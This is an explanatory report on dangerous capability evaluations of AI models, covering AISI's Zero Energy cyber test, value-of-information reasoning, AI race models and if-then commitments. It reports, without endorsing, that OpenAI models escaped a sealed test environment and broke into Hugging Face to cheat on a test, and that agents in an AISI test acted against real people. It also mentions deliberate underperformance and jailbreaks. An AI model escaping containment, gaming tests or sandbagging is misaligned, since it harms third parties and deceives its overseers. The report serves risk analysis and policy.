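# Does knowing an AI system's dangerous capabilities reduce risk if no response is agreed?

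## What a dangerous capability finding says, and who could act on it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a lethal virus. Government institutes, independent research groups and the companies that build the most capable models all run these tests. Their conclusion, called a capability finding, may be "yes", "no" or "we cannot rule it out". The people who would have to act on the finding may not have agreed on any response before it arrives.

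On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, announced that two models from the American company OpenAI had taken control of its hardest simulated company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The models had no human help and used routes that nobody had planted there. AISI ran them without their cyber safeguards, the filters and other measures that normally stop a model from helping with attacks.

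The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their computers, responded to this finding with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). In it, Peter Haigh urged organisations to reduce their exposure to the internet and patch their software faster. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), in The Jakarta Post, reports that the day before the announcement, the prime minister had promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 next year. Neither the advice nor the promise obliges anyone to act.

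### From a threat to a finding

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual testing procedure into four steps. First, testers list the ways a model could cause harm. Second, they design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the harmful acts. Third, they try to get the model to do these tasks, giving it better instructions, tools, more time or extra training to bring out its full ability. This effort is called elicitation. Fourth, success on the tasks is supposed to trigger an action, such as holding back the release or stopping training until someone has dealt with the risk.

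Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, would add a step before these. Testers should know which decision the test is for before they design anything. In their worked example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of a model, and worries that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. If the official cares only about developers who already work at such sites, the test doesn't need to cover researching the target from outside, because an insider knows the place. It should instead measure capability at lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to more important machines on the same network, because the insider lacks that skill.

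The testers also need a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, that is meant to trigger a stated response. In this case, the threshold might be the ability to write code that moves through the network undetected by standard security products. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold that testers can measure, that is relevant to the threat, and that experts can apply to the results without dispute. People who disagree about where to set the threshold should argue about it while they design the test, because once the results are in, they will know which threshold suits their interests.

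AISI's test, called Zero Energy, had a similarly narrow goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on an attacker's machine with no login details and had to recover the scrambled password of the administrator of a fictional firm's research network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. A typical success cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building and securing the network, and a model recovered the password the first time AISI used it.

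Biology is harder to test, because nobody can ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus and count how many succeed. Testers use substitute tasks, some closer to the real thing than others, and the choice of task can greatly affect the result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites two studies that show this. In one, people without expertise tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus, and those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. If 10% succeeded with the internet alone, that would mean about 34% succeeded with the model. The other was a laboratory trial in which 153 participants had to carry out several stages of practical work. It found no significant effect of AI help on whether they completed those stages.

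The two results are compatible. Turning a written protocol into a virus requires materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which the first study measured. But the second result is less reassuring than it seems, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect and the trial used models from mid-2025.

### What success and failure establish

A success shows the minimum a model can do, because the model completed the task under known conditions and later failures don't change that. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might have led to stronger results.

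The minimum applies to the task in the test, though, which was in several ways easier than a real break-in. Help Net Security reports that no security team was watching the network. One set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Haigh therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency usually sees. He also said, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

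A failure supports much less. Barnett and Thiergart point out that before testers can conclude from it that a model is safe, they must have thought of every important route to harm and be sure that no model could do the dangerous thing without being able to do the proxy task. They must also be sure that they tried well enough to draw out the model's abilities and that it did not underperform on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that it could not take Zero Energy with the tools and budget AISI gave it, but a determined criminal might supply better ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that tests of misuse work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators lose most of that advantage once a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are public or stolen. Someone who has to decide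 can therefore give weight to a success on its own, but needs an argument about how hard the testers tried before relying on a failure.

Capability is also different from tendency, meaning how a model is inclined to behave when nobody has asked it to cause harm. A model doesn't have to be disobedient to be dangerous, since a perfectly obedient one may help a criminal, and a disobedient model may be too weak to hurt anybody. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that involved both capability and tendency. Models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. Screening customers is meant to prevent misuse, and sealing a test environment is meant to contain a model that acts on its own, so neither can replace the other.

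The risk from a model depends on who uses it as well as on its capabilities and tendencies. CSIS describes a ladder that each person or group has partly built before AI adds any rungs. If a model explains uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges, that person is still about as far from a bomb as before. The same explanation could be very useful to a state with a civilian nuclear programme. Unless a finding includes whom the model helps and which obstacle it helps them overcome, a government has little idea which obstacle to strengthen.

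### Testing with and without safeguards

Zero Energy tested a model without safeguards, a version ordinary customers never get. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* why testers should run such tests anyway. Users can get around safeguards with cleverly worded requests, known as jailbreaks, or sometimes remove them by fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of their own. Thieves can steal the model's weights. Testing without safeguards gives an estimate of what these people would gain.

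Testing the model with its safeguards on shows how well the protections hold up against the attacks that testers tried. Since people keep inventing new jailbreaks, it gives only a lower bound on the harm that someone could do. Bowen and colleagues set out what a company might conclude from each combination of results:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards, the model refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, the model still helps |
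|---|---|---|
| **Testers find no dangerous capability** | Release is likely safe, even with public weights | Release may be safe, but the company needs better safeguards before its next, abler model |
| **Testers find a dangerous capability** | Release may be safe through the company's own service, with restrictions and well-guarded weights | The company should not release the model in any form until its safeguards are stronger |

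The same researchers tested this on models of the time in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a plainer version of the argument. They had no access to the models without their safeguards, so they used harmless chemistry questions as a rough measure of dangerous knowledge, then rewrote them as requests from someone building a chemical weapon. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same on the harmless questions, at 70 to 75%, so those scores alone would not have shown that GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

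Bowen and colleagues surveyed the industry and found that companies rarely reported tests both with and without safeguards, and that outside evaluators mostly saw models with safeguards on. AISI's access to the Astra models without safeguards is an improvement. But a headline about a model without safeguards doesn't show how much of its ability an ordinary attacker can use today.

### Who could act

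The developer is the most obvious party to act on a finding. It can delay a release, limit access to vetted customers, add safeguards, guard the weights better or stop training. However, these measures affect only its own model. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that models with public weights trail the leading models by four to six months, and expects them to have abilities like Astra's during 2027. OpenAI's filters will not apply to those models. A developer's response to such a finding may therefore give other people some months to act, and the benefit depends on what they do in that time.

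Governments can warn, fund defences, require tests or safeguards by law, and negotiate with one another. They can also strengthen obstacles to misuse outside the AI industry. In biology, the standard example is screening orders for synthetic DNA so that companies do not unknowingly ship the ingredients of a pathogen. The United States has had a screening framework since 2023. A revision was due in August 2025, and CSIS found it still unfinished a year later.

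Defenders are the people who would otherwise suffer the harm. Software maintainers can find and repair the flaws a model would exploit, and network operators can disconnect systems they cannot protect. Health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks and prepare vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly. Most of this work is slow, so defenders have the most to gain from learning about a finding early.

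Customers may overlook their power to demand evidence about an AI system before they buy it. The British technology trade association techUK observes in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* that most operators of essential services buy their AI instead of building it, which makes the purchase a natural time to ask. A water company, for example, can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen test results.

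The public acts mostly through others, by voting, complaining, reporting and campaigning. Outside researchers can act more directly if developers publish their methods, by checking whether a test was any good and suggesting improvements, as *model evals for dangerous capabilities* notes. But a detailed write-up may itself contain dangerous information.

Mengesha observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that none of these groups has authority over all the others, but a good response needs several of them at once. If they have never exchanged plans, they will have the important conversations for the first time during the crisis.

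### The parts of a response plan

A response plan is an agreed statement of who will do what, by when and with what authority, if testers find a given capability. Mengesha proposes that companies, agencies and infrastructure operators file such plans with a public authority in a standard if-then form that names the trigger, the action and the resources. He also draws on fields such as nuclear safety and public health, where institutions assign responsibilities before an emergency and set deadlines for raising the alarm. Combining these elements gives a plan six parts. The hospital group in this example is invented, but the action comes from Haigh's advice.

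| Part | What the hospital group might write down |
|---|---|
| Trigger | AISI reports that a model has taken over a well-defended test network without human help |
| Action | Take offline every internet-facing system that staff cannot patch or monitor |
| Responsible person | The head of IT operations |
| Authority | The head of IT may shut a system down without asking the board |
| Resources | Money for replacement systems and for overtime |
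| Deadline | Fourteen days after the report |

The plan fails if any row is missing, but the failure differs by row. Without a trigger, managers argue over whether this is the result they were waiting for. A head of IT who has the responsibility but not the authority spends the fourteen days trying to get on the board's agenda. The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy covers the action in some detail and includes one time limit, that organisations should deal with vulnerabilities within hours, but each organisation still has to find the person, the powers and the money for itself. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, so many organisations had presumably heard it before and not followed it.

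People disagree about what a finding is worth when nobody has planned a response. Some think it is useless because it commits no one to anything and so changes no decisions. Others reply that people can't plan for a danger they haven't heard of, so the finding is useful because it lets them start. Still others think that measuring can do harm. *measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who has worked on several measurement projects, argues that a well-known graph of AI progress has served companies and investors better than the public. That complaint is about measures of general ability, which have more obvious commercial appeal than tests of hacking or virology. But tests of dangerous capabilities can do harm in other ways. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action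 against real people, after which it paused its riskiest tests to tighten security.

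## When information improves a decision, and when it does not

Decision theorists have a standard way of putting a number on what a finding is worth. Ronald Howard set it out in 1966 in *Information Value Theory*, a short paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an uncertain fact to a company before it makes a choice, and asked how much the company should pay. Put in terms of losses, his answer is:

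*value of information = average loss from the best choice made without it − average loss when the choice can depend on it*

The averages weight each outcome by its probability. If the company would make the same choice whatever the clairvoyant revealed, the two losses are equal and the information, however alarming, is worth nothing to the company.

Howard's example was a company bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or what the lowest rival bid will be, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, with an average profit of about 0.28. Learning its own cost first would add about 0.01 to that profit, while learning the rival's bid would add 0.28, which is 27 times as much. The rival's bid is only twice as uncertain as the cost, so uncertainty alone can't explain the difference. If the company knows the rival's bid,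 it can go just below and win, or stay out if the price is too low, whereas knowing its cost only lets it adjust a bid that may still lose. These figures assume perfect information, so Howard took them as upper limits on the value of any real study of the same question.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures in arbitrary units. A developer is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If the model is dangerous and is released without safeguards, it causes 100 units of harm. The developer has safeguards ready that would reduce the harm to 20 units, but switching them on causes a loss of 10 units because they annoy customers and slow the service down.

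Without a test, ordinary release has a 20% chance of losing 100, for an average loss of 20. Release with safeguards always loses 10 and has a 20% chance of losing 20 more, for an average loss of 14. So the developer switches the safeguards on. With a perfect test, it can switch them on only when the model is dangerous. It then loses 30 in one case out of five, or 6 on average. The test reduces the average loss from 14 to 6, so it is worth 8.

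All of that 8 comes from the cases where the test shows the model is safe, which happens four times out of five and saves the developer the 10 it would have spent on safeguards. Learning that the model is dangerous changes nothing, because the developer would have used the safeguards anyway. In this example, a perfect test saves the developer money but prevents no harm.

Real tests miss some dangerous models. Suppose this one misses a fifth of them, perhaps because the testers' elicitation was weak, and never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 models, 20 are dangerous. The test catches 16, with a loss of 30 each, and misses four, with a loss of 100 each. The average loss per model is 8.8, and the value of the test falls to 5.2. If the test missed more than about 57% of dangerous models, it would be worth nothing to this developer. Safeguards reduce the expected loss whenever the chance of danger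 is above 12.5%, and the chance would still be higher than that after a clean result, so the developer would switch them on whatever the test found.

Without prepared safeguards, the developer can only improvise some. These add a loss of 40 and cut the harm from a dangerous model to 70, for a total loss of 110, while doing nothing loses 100. So the developer will release the model in the ordinary way whatever the test result, and even a perfect test is worth 0. This is the case people have in mind when they call findings useless without a plan.

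But the developer may also be able to withhold the model, at a cost of 25 in lost business. Without a test it wouldn't do this, because ordinary release loses only 20 on average. With a perfect test it withholds the one model in five that is dangerous and loses 5 on average. The test is worth 15, even though the developer has no safeguards. All of this value comes from results that show a model is dangerous, because the developer then withholds it and prevents the harm. Even a test that missed 60% of dangerous models would be worth 6, because success on the test is still good evidence of danger when many dangerous models fail it.

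Willingness to wait is therefore a response, and it takes no engineering. A developer that can withhold its own model can get some value from a finding without anyone else's agreement, but it needs a reason to withhold. Suppose that it again has its prepared safeguards, but that nine-tenths of any harm falls on other people. If the model is dangerous, the developer's own loss is 10 from ordinary release, 12 from release with safeguards and 25 from withholding. It will choose ordinary release even if it knows about the danger, so the test has no value when the developer alone decides. A rule that made it switch on the safeguards after a positive result would cut the average loss to everyone from 20 to 6. In a case like this, an agreed response matters because the developer has the power to act but doesn't bear most of the harm, a problem that a better test wouldn't fix.

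### Warning time and preparation time

The example so far treats safeguards as either ready or missing, but a developer can build missing safeguards if it has time. Suppose building them takes six months and adds 2 to the developer's loss, and the developer won't hold the model back. A perfect test gives it a warning some months before a dangerous model is due for release. The table shows its average loss.

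| | No test | Warning three months ahead | Warning nine months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer builds nothing in advance** | 20 | 20 | 6.4 |
| **Developer builds safeguards in advance** | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With nine months' warning, the developer does slightly better by waiting. It spends the 2 only in the one case in five where it needs to build, so it loses 6.4 on average. A developer that builds in advance spends the 2 every time and loses 8. This supports the view that a finding is useful because it lets planning begin.

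With three months' warning, the developer that waited knows exactly what is coming but still loses 20, the same as if it had never run the test. So a missing plan matters most when warning time is shorter than preparation time. The test and the preparation also make each other more useful. In the three-month case, the test alone doesn't reduce the loss and preparation alone reduces it by 4, but together they reduce it by 12.

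Nobody knows beforehand how long the warning will be. With these figures, the developer should wait only if it is at least 88% sure of getting six months or more. If the warning is short, building early is worthwhile even when the chance of danger is as low as 3%, because it costs little compared with the harm. The answer would be different for a response that was expensive to prepare or might turn out to be the wrong one, such as a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody ends up making.

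A delay can make up for missing preparation if someone uses it to prepare. Suppose the developer has three months' warning and has built no safeguards, but is willing to postpone the release by another three months, with each month of delay adding 5 to its loss. That gives it time to finish the safeguards, and its average loss is 9.4, not much more than the 8 it would have lost by building them early. If it postponed the release and still built nothing, it would suffer the full harm in addition to the loss from the delay.

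Actual preparation times range from hours for some software patches to more than a year for the overdue revision of the American DNA screening framework. Six months may be optimistic for anything that needs several agencies to agree.

Findings also become outdated. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a doctoral dissertation from Howard's research programme at Stanford, treats information as losing value over time until its owner replenishes it. In AI, a test that finds no dangerous capability loses value quickly, because the developer may have since changed the model or replaced it with a more capable one. A test that does find a dangerous capability lasts longer as evidence of what that model can do, but it no longer gives anyone a head start once rivals have caught up.

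### How late a test detects a capability

A test may also detect a danger late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their illustrations, and assume that AI systems move up it over time. Different tests check for different levels. A test never detects a level above the system's true level, but it may miss a level at or below it. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. Like AISI's "floor", it is a minimum, and the true level may be higher.

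The important quantity is the detection rate, which describes how well the tests cover each stretch of the capability scale. If the rate is *k* per unit and the system is a distance *d* past the capability threshold, the chance that testers still haven't noticed is e^(−*kd*). For example, if the threshold is 5 and the detection rate is 0.5, a system that has reached 10 still has an 8% chance of having gone unnoticed. With a rate of 2, that chance is practically zero.

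Bova and colleagues compared strong and weak testing, assuming that danger rises by one unit per step of AI progress. When the tests detected that a model had crossed the threshold, they did so an average of 0.5 steps late with strong testing and 1.5 steps late with weak testing. They then supposed that testers had run out of money for harder tests, so that the detection rate dropped to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of never detecting the crossing rose to about 10% with strong testing and 40% with weak testing. When they also moved the threshold above the point where testing thinned out, both kinds of testing missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. A developer that sets a high threshold therefore has to pay for tests at and above that level, or it probably won't find out when a model crosses it.

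Suppose that one step of progress takes six months. Strong tests then detect that a model has crossed the threshold three months late on average, and weak tests nine months late. If the threshold is set nine months of progress before harm becomes possible, strong tests leave an average of six months to prepare and weak tests leave none. Even strong tests would be more than three months late about 37% of the time, leaving less than six months to prepare. To be 90% sure of having six months, the developer would have to set the threshold about 13 months of progress before harm becomes possible with strong tests, and nearly three years before with weak ones. The much earlier threshold needed with weak tests would catch many models that are still harmless.

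Bova and colleagues think it would be a mistake to put all the effort into tests around the threshold. Testers who look only for the crossing can't see a system approaching it, so nobody starts to prepare, and governments may cut the money for testing because nothing seems to be happening. They recommend splitting the budget between harder tests and tests near the level that current systems have reached. On AISI's Zero Energy, models went from never succeeding to succeeding in every completed run, with nothing in between. Testing them on a series of easier networks would have better shown how fast they were approaching that point.

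Better tests wouldn't remove some of the obstacles the paper lists. Competition shortens the time that companies allow for testing and can take money away from new tests. In the paper's simulation, early funding keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but then AI systems overtake the tests and the error grows suddenly, perhaps after everyone has come to believe that the danger is well understood. The paper also describes motivated reasoning, in which a company facing a deadline dismisses the first warning as a false positive and puts its effort into justifying the dismissal. The test has then given a correct, early warning, but the company still treats the system as safer than it is. A response agreed beforehand would be most useful here, since it would leave the company less room to argue that the warning is false.

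The model assumes that every danger testers detect is real, but companies can't assume this when they decide whether to delay a product. It also puts all dangers on one scale, although an AI system may be good at hacking and poor at biology. Bova and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration. They looked at real evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, but found it hard to infer detection rates from them. Their work therefore explains how testing can be late and what makes it later, but it can't be used to estimate how late today's tests are.

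### When rivals learn as well

Free information can't hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. This isn't guaranteed when several actors compete and react to what the others know. Howard joked that his bidding example showed the payoff from industrial espionage, but he counted only the spy's profit.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when everyone has the information. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI (not how dangerous its models are), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, a disaster hurts everyone equally. The teams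 also feel some enmity towards one another, and at maximum enmity a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities may be anything from 0 to 2. The results depend on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capabilities, including its own.** Each has an even chance of winning. Suppose both take full precautions and one of them considers giving up one percentage point of safety. Its chance of winning would rise by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it would now run an extra one-point risk of disaster, which also comes to half a point. The gain and the cost cancel out, so neither team cuts corners and the risk of disaster is zero.
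- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A weak team now knows that it will probably lose, so it has little to lose by taking risks, and taking risks improves its chances. The teams settle where neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. A team with a capability of 2 takes full precautions, a team with 1 takes half, and a team near 0 takes almost none. The abler team still wins, so a disaster is most likely when both teams are weak. The overall risk is 33%.
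- **Each team knows both capabilities.** Now the leader has to protect its lead. Suppose its lead is 0.1 and its safety is 0.5. The rival can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.4, and it will, because it would rather have a 40% chance of success than let the leader win. The leader expects this and keeps cutting until its safety is 0.1, when even a rival with no precautions could not overtake it. That leaves a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can afford full precautions. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

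Each team in this model uses accurate information sensibly, yet together they become less safe. Knowing both teams' capabilities can, however, be safer than knowing only one's own. If a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own, and capabilities run only from 0 to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both. With less enmity, a leader needs a smaller lead before it can be careful.

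*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, two states race for a dangerous military technology, and the weaker one can win by luck. The race's "decisiveness" is how much a lead matters. When decisiveness is 6, for example, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning, and a state with a lead of 0.5 has a 95% chance.

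This qualifies the earlier result a good deal. When capabilities are public, some states discover that they are close to a rival and cut their precautions, while others discover that they are far apart and compete less. In the main illustration of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where the states are fairly hostile, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a small cut in precautions no longer gives much of an advantage and a leader with a close rival can be careful again. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that states which don't know their own capability are at least as safe as states which do, but states could hardly choose such ignorance as a policy.

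Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the different cases with history. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly in response. In 1961, it discovered that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Accurate public information might have prevented some of that race. But the public launch of the first Soviet satellite made the Americans speed up their own delayed programme, because the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, because the researchers picked them to fit its categories and nobody can measure how decisive those races were.

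Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others, who found that a wide gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that a laggard which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Announcing that one country is far ahead could therefore calm a mildly hostile rival but alarm a very hostile one.

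Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race's decisiveness to be low in a new field and to rise as the route to success becomes clear, as it did with the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans were spending heavily and worrying less about safety. Bova and colleagues describe AI companies as investing to exploit predictable returns from larger models, which seems closer to the situation in 1942 than in 1940. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, so this is a judgement about the industry, but if it is right, publishing how far each competitor has got is riskier now than it was a few years ago.

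In the simplest version of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster, but every AI developer trains and tests models that might do harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to cover this and found that the risk rises when the loser's precautions matter too, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and so takes fewer precautions.

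A dangerous capability finding gives competitors more than one kind of information. AISI's Zero Energy results gave OpenAI's rivals a fairly exact target to match, but they were also evidence of how much damage such models could do, which should make the rivals more cautious. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, expected safety never falls, and may rise, when competitors think a disaster would harm them more.

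Whether evidence of danger can slow a race without an agreement depends on whether racing is in each competitor's interest. People usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. If that description is right, the evidence changes nothing unless the competitors can also make a deal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes it for AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the board, and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, that people may overestimate the prize, and that the added risks fall on the racer as well. If this argument holds, good evidence of danger could persuade even a selfish competitor to slow down without an agreement.

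Knowledge can be part of such a deal. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Unlike publication, the pact gives the laggard useful information only on condition that it holds back. The pact can sometimes enforce itself, because both sides do better by keeping it. A testing institute could borrow part of the idea by giving defenders the details of an attack while keeping exact success rates and costs from competing developers, though this would make the test harder for outsiders to check.

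## Agreeing the response in advance: if-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule, set before the test result is known, that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay its work until they are. In 2023 the testing organisation METR proposed that developers publish sets of these commitments, which it called responsible scaling policies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the proposal, explained it to a wider audience in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have one by a summit in France in early 2025.

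Karnofsky has a stake in the subject. He is married to Anthropic's president, as he disclosed in the paper, and he joined the company in January 2025.

### Building a commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. If a model could answer questions and diagnose problems as well as a human expert, anyone who wanted to make a weapon could use it as an adviser.

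The commitment starts with a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep knowledge of the field. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. The companies' own thresholds were vaguer. OpenAI's, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", which leaves room for disagreement about whether a model that does well on tests has crossed the threshold.

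In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky suggests limiting thresholds to capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and have a real chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The protections should also be hard to build, because a developer can add cheap and quick ones now. He thinks AI-assisted fraud may fail the damage test, since banks would probably improve their fraud detection after the first incidents. Weapons advice passes because even the first incident could be catastrophic.

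The next step is testing, which has to use substitutes for making a real weapon. Karnofsky suggests laboratory tasks with a harmless germ. He also suggests having a human expert stand in for the model over a chat service to see where people need help, then turning those conversations into quick questions for real models. The simplest tests just ask about biology. A model that fails them would probably be a poor adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model would be a good one, so these tests are useful only while models are weak.

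Karnofsky therefore wants each threshold to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test anyone could run within a year or so. Here, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeds, testers have no practical way left to show that it is below the threshold, and the developer should act as if the model may have crossed it.

The tests also have to leave time to respond, so a commitment can include a buffer by starting the response when a model gets close to the threshold. This has proved difficult. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold margin of scale between the models it tested and the threshold. After a year, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three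 days late and left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests. The company considered the risk from these lapses minimal. It also removed the fixed margin from the policy.

If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must have safeguards that reliably stop even determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and security that makes terrorists very unlikely to obtain the model's weights. The developer can test the safeguards by hiring a team to attack them, and count them as good enough only if the team fails. It can check its security against guidelines from the research organisation RAND on how much security is needed to stop different kinds of thieves. Releasing the weights to the public would break the commitment, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. Karnofsky leaves open whether a ban on public weights would do more good than harm, since open models have large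 benefits.

A developer that lacks these safeguards is not allowed to release the model or even store it. In practice, it has to pause development before the model reaches the threshold.

Someone also has to check that the developer keeps its commitments. In 2024 developers mostly checked themselves, though some planned to inform their boards and commission outside audits. Karnofsky hoped that formal standards and independent audits would follow within a year or two, and then regulation based on what had worked. He did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

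Even a perfect if-then commitment covers only the developer's part of a response plan. Karnofsky notes that controls on materials and DNA synthesis might stop even someone with expert advice, but an AI company can't promise those controls.

### Why decide beforehand

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects AI systems that can advise on weapons next year would expect an if-then commitment to produce strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such systems are decades away would expect it to require little more than some testing.

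A commitment also gives a company a reason to start building safeguards before it needs them, which matters most when building them takes longer than the warning time. Anthropic said several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its stricter standard in time.

Commercial pressure is another reason to agree a response in advance. It is easier to promise to protect a product before it exists, when no deadline gives managers a motive to dismiss a warning. But the developer must still keep the promise once customers are waiting. In the earlier example, the developer that bears only a tenth of the harm is 2 units worse off if it adds safeguards to a dangerous model than if it releases the model normally, and 15 units worse off if it withholds the model. It would keep either promise only if breaking it brought a larger loss, for instance to its reputation.

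This fits Karnofsky's later account of Anthropic's experience in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks the company's policy worked mainly because missing a public goal would be embarrassing. That was enough to get weapons filters built. The filters needed many departments to cooperate, because somebody had to fit them into the products, handle complaints from customers they wrongly blocked, and persuade partner companies to run them too.

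The policy's next level was far more demanding. Most people took it to require protection against theft by states, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked the capabilities that would trigger that level. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but a company can escape a demanding commitment either by breaking it or by deciding that its condition has not been met. A stricter promised response therefore makes it more important for someone outside the company to judge the test results.

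Karnofsky concluded that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is useful progress, but the company chose the goal and graded the result itself.

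### What the companies promised

When Karnofsky compared the three main frameworks in 2024, they had similar thresholds for weapons advice but differed in how firmly they fixed the response:

| Framework in 2024 | What a crossed threshold required | Where the company had room |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No release of a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and no further development if it was still "critical" | It scored the remaining risk itself |
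| Anthropic | Strong protection against misuse and theft, with a pause if this was not ready | It could revise the policy |
| Google DeepMind | A halt to release or development, or extra measures such as more precise early-warning tests | It chose the safeguards case by case |

Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, as the policy allowed. Staff had disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by the company's own skilled engineers, and the new version excluded such theft. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the company made the change the same month it first put the standard into force.

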